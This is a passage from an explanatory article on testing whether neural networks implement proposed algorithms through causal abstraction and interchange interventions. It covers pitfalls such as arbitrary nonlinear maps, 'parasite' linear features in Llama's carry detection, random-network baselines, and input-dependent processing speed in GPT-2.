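new pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ ∘ gᵢ

After t loops, the first t answers are correct under both rules. But if a researcher overwrites p₅ after loop 10, the error stays at position 5 under the first rule, while under the second, the next loop removes it from that position. A rule like the second could explain the repair, though Zhang and colleagues did not identify the network's actual rule. The failed swap therefore rules out a mapping to an algorithm that stores its answers, but not to one that recomputes them.

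To predict the result of a swap, the researcher should run the proposed algorithm from the swapped state for as many steps as the network has left. In breadth-first search, a wrongly added vertex should stay, whereas in value iteration, a swap many steps before the end should have almost no effect. If the network may be repairing its state, the researcher can swap the state just before the network uses it or repeat the swap in every remaining loop.

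### Can any network match any algorithm?

In these examples, the researcher knows where the network keeps its lists or answers. In a trained network, the researcher usually has to learn a function that translates the network's state into the algorithm's. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this function may be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. A match found this way therefore doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm.

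The most important condition is that no two inputs produce the same internal state in any layer, so each state identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated function can then work like a lookup table. It recovers both inputs from their states, works out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and returns a state from which the network gives that answer. For each possible output, every layer must therefore have a state that leads to it. The network also needs enough layers and enough numbers per layer to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

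Because of that last condition, a six-layer network still cannot hold nine successive search states in separate layers. But if a nine-layer network triples its search range at each layer and finishes in layer 2, an unrestricted function could still assign one step of breadth-first search to each of the nine layers, and every swap would succeed.

The problem also appears in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. With a flexible nonlinear function, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a model with 410 million parameters, this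 accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this result to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if any mapping from physical to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the formal result and still count such a network as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the function lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. However, they do not think that every such implementation explains the network. A good explanation should predict what the network does on untried inputs, which a lookup table cannot do.

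### A linear map can also mislead

An obvious reply is to allow only simple functions, such as rotations of the state or other linear maps. In the experiment with the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress and came close to perfect only late in training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the restriction. A linear map would miss any variables that the network stores nonlinearly.

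Even a restricted map can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes linear maps that combine two unrelated directions in a network's state. The first differs between the two inputs but does not affect the answer, while the second does affect it. Swapping values along a mixture of the two turns a difference in the first into a change along the second, which can change the answer.

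For example, suppose u records whether a certain edge is present, but no later layer reads u, and w pushes the answer towards "reachable". At an early layer, before the network has computed an answer, w is zero, and the state (u, w) might be (−1, 0) in the base and (1, 0) in the source. Swapping u alone changes the base state to (1, 0) and leaves the answer the same. But suppose a learned map rotates the state by 45 degrees and a researcher swaps the coordinate (u + w)/√2, which is −0.71 in the base and 0.71 in the source. The base state becomes (0, 1), and because w is now 1, the answer may change to "reachable". This looks like a successful exchange of search states, although the network never uses u.

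Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a case of this in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The proposed algorithm uses a variable for whether the ones digits produce a carry. Pure rotations could not locate this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions gave a high swap accuracy. When they removed those two dimensions from the model's state, addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%, so addition hardly depended on the supposed carry variable. With the same kind of map, they could also make the carry signal change the sum by amounts other than ten, although a real carry always adds exactly ten.

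In one proposed geometric check, the researcher moves the model's state through the learned two-dimensional plane and records how the output changes. In cases where the mapping was false, the inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the output changed along the other. For a feature that models do use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs.

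Removing a cell is an imperfect test by itself because language models can compensate for missing parts. A network that repairs its state, like the one trained on A₅, might also still work after a single removal. A false match does not prove that the variable is absent either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that Llama might represent the carry nonlinearly.

### Untrained networks and unfamiliar graphs

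Another safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on networks that cannot have learned the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns this into a statistical test. The researcher measures how well the explanation fits the trained network, then applies the same method to B networks with random weights and computes

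p = (1 + number of random networks with at least as good a fit) / (B + 1)

If none of 99 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 0.01. If a flexible map reaches 100% on all of them, p is 1, and the perfect score on the trained network is no evidence for the mapping. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to repeat every choice for each random network. Someone who picked the best of 2,002 mappings for the trained network must also pick the best of 2,002 for each random one.

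A low p-value rules out only the possibility that the method would find the algorithm in any network. The trained network may still run a different algorithm that resembles the proposed one. Saparov and colleagues' method, for instance, found path merging even in a network that usually gave wrong answers. Researchers therefore also need to compare competing algorithms on the same network, using swaps for which they predict different answers, such as those with the edge 3–4 missing.

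The third reply to the flexibility objection is to test whether the map generalizes. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher can learn it from a limited sample. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that mappings can be useful for prediction. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would answer unfamiliar versions of a task correctly.

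For a graph search, a researcher could learn the translation function on ten-vertex chains and test it on chains with other vertex names, on trees, and on graphs with cycles. Breadth-first search uses the same update rule on all of these graphs. If the function works only on chains, the mapping may still describe how the network handles chains, but it gives no reason to expect correct answers on other graphs.

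### When the pace depends on the input

A mapping can fail on some inputs because the network runs the right algorithm at different speeds on different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found a possible case in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They considered several stages of the calculation: the three numbers are separate, the network has added two of them, and it has the full sum. For each layer and stage, they searched for a linear subspace that held that stage's quantities and tested it with swaps.

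Swaps of the separate numbers worked well up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only swaps of the full sum worked. In between, the accuracy for the separate numbers and for the partial sums changed gradually, and no single stage fully described a layer. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and can add those two before it reaches the third.

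An accuracy of 70% at a layer could mean that the mapping is right for most inputs or misleading for all of them. Pîslar and colleagues assume that the network is at different stages for different inputs, so they combine several causal models. They assign each input to one model, and inputs that fit none of the others go to a trivial model that makes no claims about intermediate steps. The trivial model is always accurate, so a combined explanation should be scored on both its accuracy on swaps and the share of inputs it explains without the trivial model.

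They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate a set of only 64 short logical expressions. At layer 10, no single model was perfectly accurate on more than half the inputs. One combination of two models was perfectly accurate on 75% of the inputs, and another on 88%. These figures describe the data better than they support a prediction, because the procedure assigned inputs to models using the results of the same swaps. An independent test would need a rule that assigns new inputs to a stage before the swap.

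For search, states can be matched by layer index or by progress. Suppose a looped network moves two edges per loop on an intact chain, the source, but only one per loop on the base, the same chain with the edge 4–5 missing. After loop 2, the source run has reached {1, …, 5} and the base run {1, 2, 3}. If the mapping assigns s₂ to loop 2 for every input, these states should be the same set, and replacing the base state with the source state should not change the output. But the source state includes node 5, which is beyond the gap in the base chain, so the network outputs yes after the swap, and the mapping fails.

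Matching by progress treats the source state after loop 2 as s₄. Breadth-first search that continues from {1, …, 5} on the broken chain reaches vertex 10, so the prediction is correct. In a looped network, the researcher can also swap states from different loops that have made equal progress, because the same weights will process them. This is harder with separate layers, since layer 5 may not correctly process a state in the form that layer 3 produces.

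Matching by progress also makes it easier to fit a wrong mapping. If each of 100 inputs to a six-layer network can have its own ordered mapping, there are 2,002¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³³⁰. The researcher therefore has to fix a rule for the pace in advance. For the running-product networks, the rule can be that position i should settle at about loop i/v, where v is the measured speed. For a graph search, a researcher could train a probe on some graphs to read how far the search has got, then use its readings on new graphs to predict which swaps will change the answer. Where parts of a search advance separately, as in the Sokoban network, the probe would need to read each part's progress separately.
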